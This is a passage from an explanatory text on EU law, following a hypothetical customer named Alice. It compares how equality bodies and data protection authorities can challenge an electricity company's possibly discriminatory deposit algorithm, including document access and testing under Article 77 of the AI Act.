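| Grounds | None required | Those in the directives, plus any in national law |

In the Deliveroo cases, the data protection fine was fifty times what the labour court awarded the unions, but the fine went to the state. The size of a fine is also a poor measure of how much a decision helps victims, since an equality body that wins a single court case may obtain a ruling that every other company has to follow.

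Another reason a consumer association may find data protection law easier to use is that the EU's 2020 directive on collective consumer actions covers breaches of the GDPR but not of the Racial Equality Directive. Unless national law extends the procedure to discrimination claims, the association could use it to claim for thousands of customers whose data the electricity company processed unlawfully, but not for the same customers as victims of ethnic discrimination.

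Article 77 of the AI Act should reduce the equality bodies' disadvantage. It gives authorities that protect fundamental rights access to documents that the Act requires, such as a provider's technical documentation, which could contain the results of a bias test. The provider must delete the sensitive data after correcting the bias, but a table showing that the system rejected 20% of one group and 10% of another identifies nobody and can stay in the documentation.

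Before the 2026 amendment, equality bodies could request the documents directly under Article 77. They now have to ask the market surveillance authority, which supervises products under the AI Act. The authority must obtain the documents from the company if necessary and hand them over without undue delay. The European Parliament and Council present the change as a way of reinforcing cooperation, and equality bodies keep any right under other laws to approach companies directly. An equality body without such a right now depends on how quickly the authority acts. If the documents are not enough to establish whether there has been a breach, the equality body can ask the authority to organise a technical test of a high-risk system.

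Such a test could settle what Alice's explanation leaves open, because the testers could run thousands of realistic applications through the system and compare the results for areas with different populations. But the AI Act requires little documentation for systems that are not high-risk, and it is unclear whether setting electricity deposits counts as assessing creditworthiness, which would make the software high-risk. If it does not, the equality body would have to rely on its national powers of investigation.

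Alice can choose between the two authorities only if the deposit disproportionately affects an ethnic minority. Otherwise, an equality body whose mandate follows the EU directives has no grounds to investigate, but the data protection authority can still demand the model and ask why her address counts for more than her payment record.
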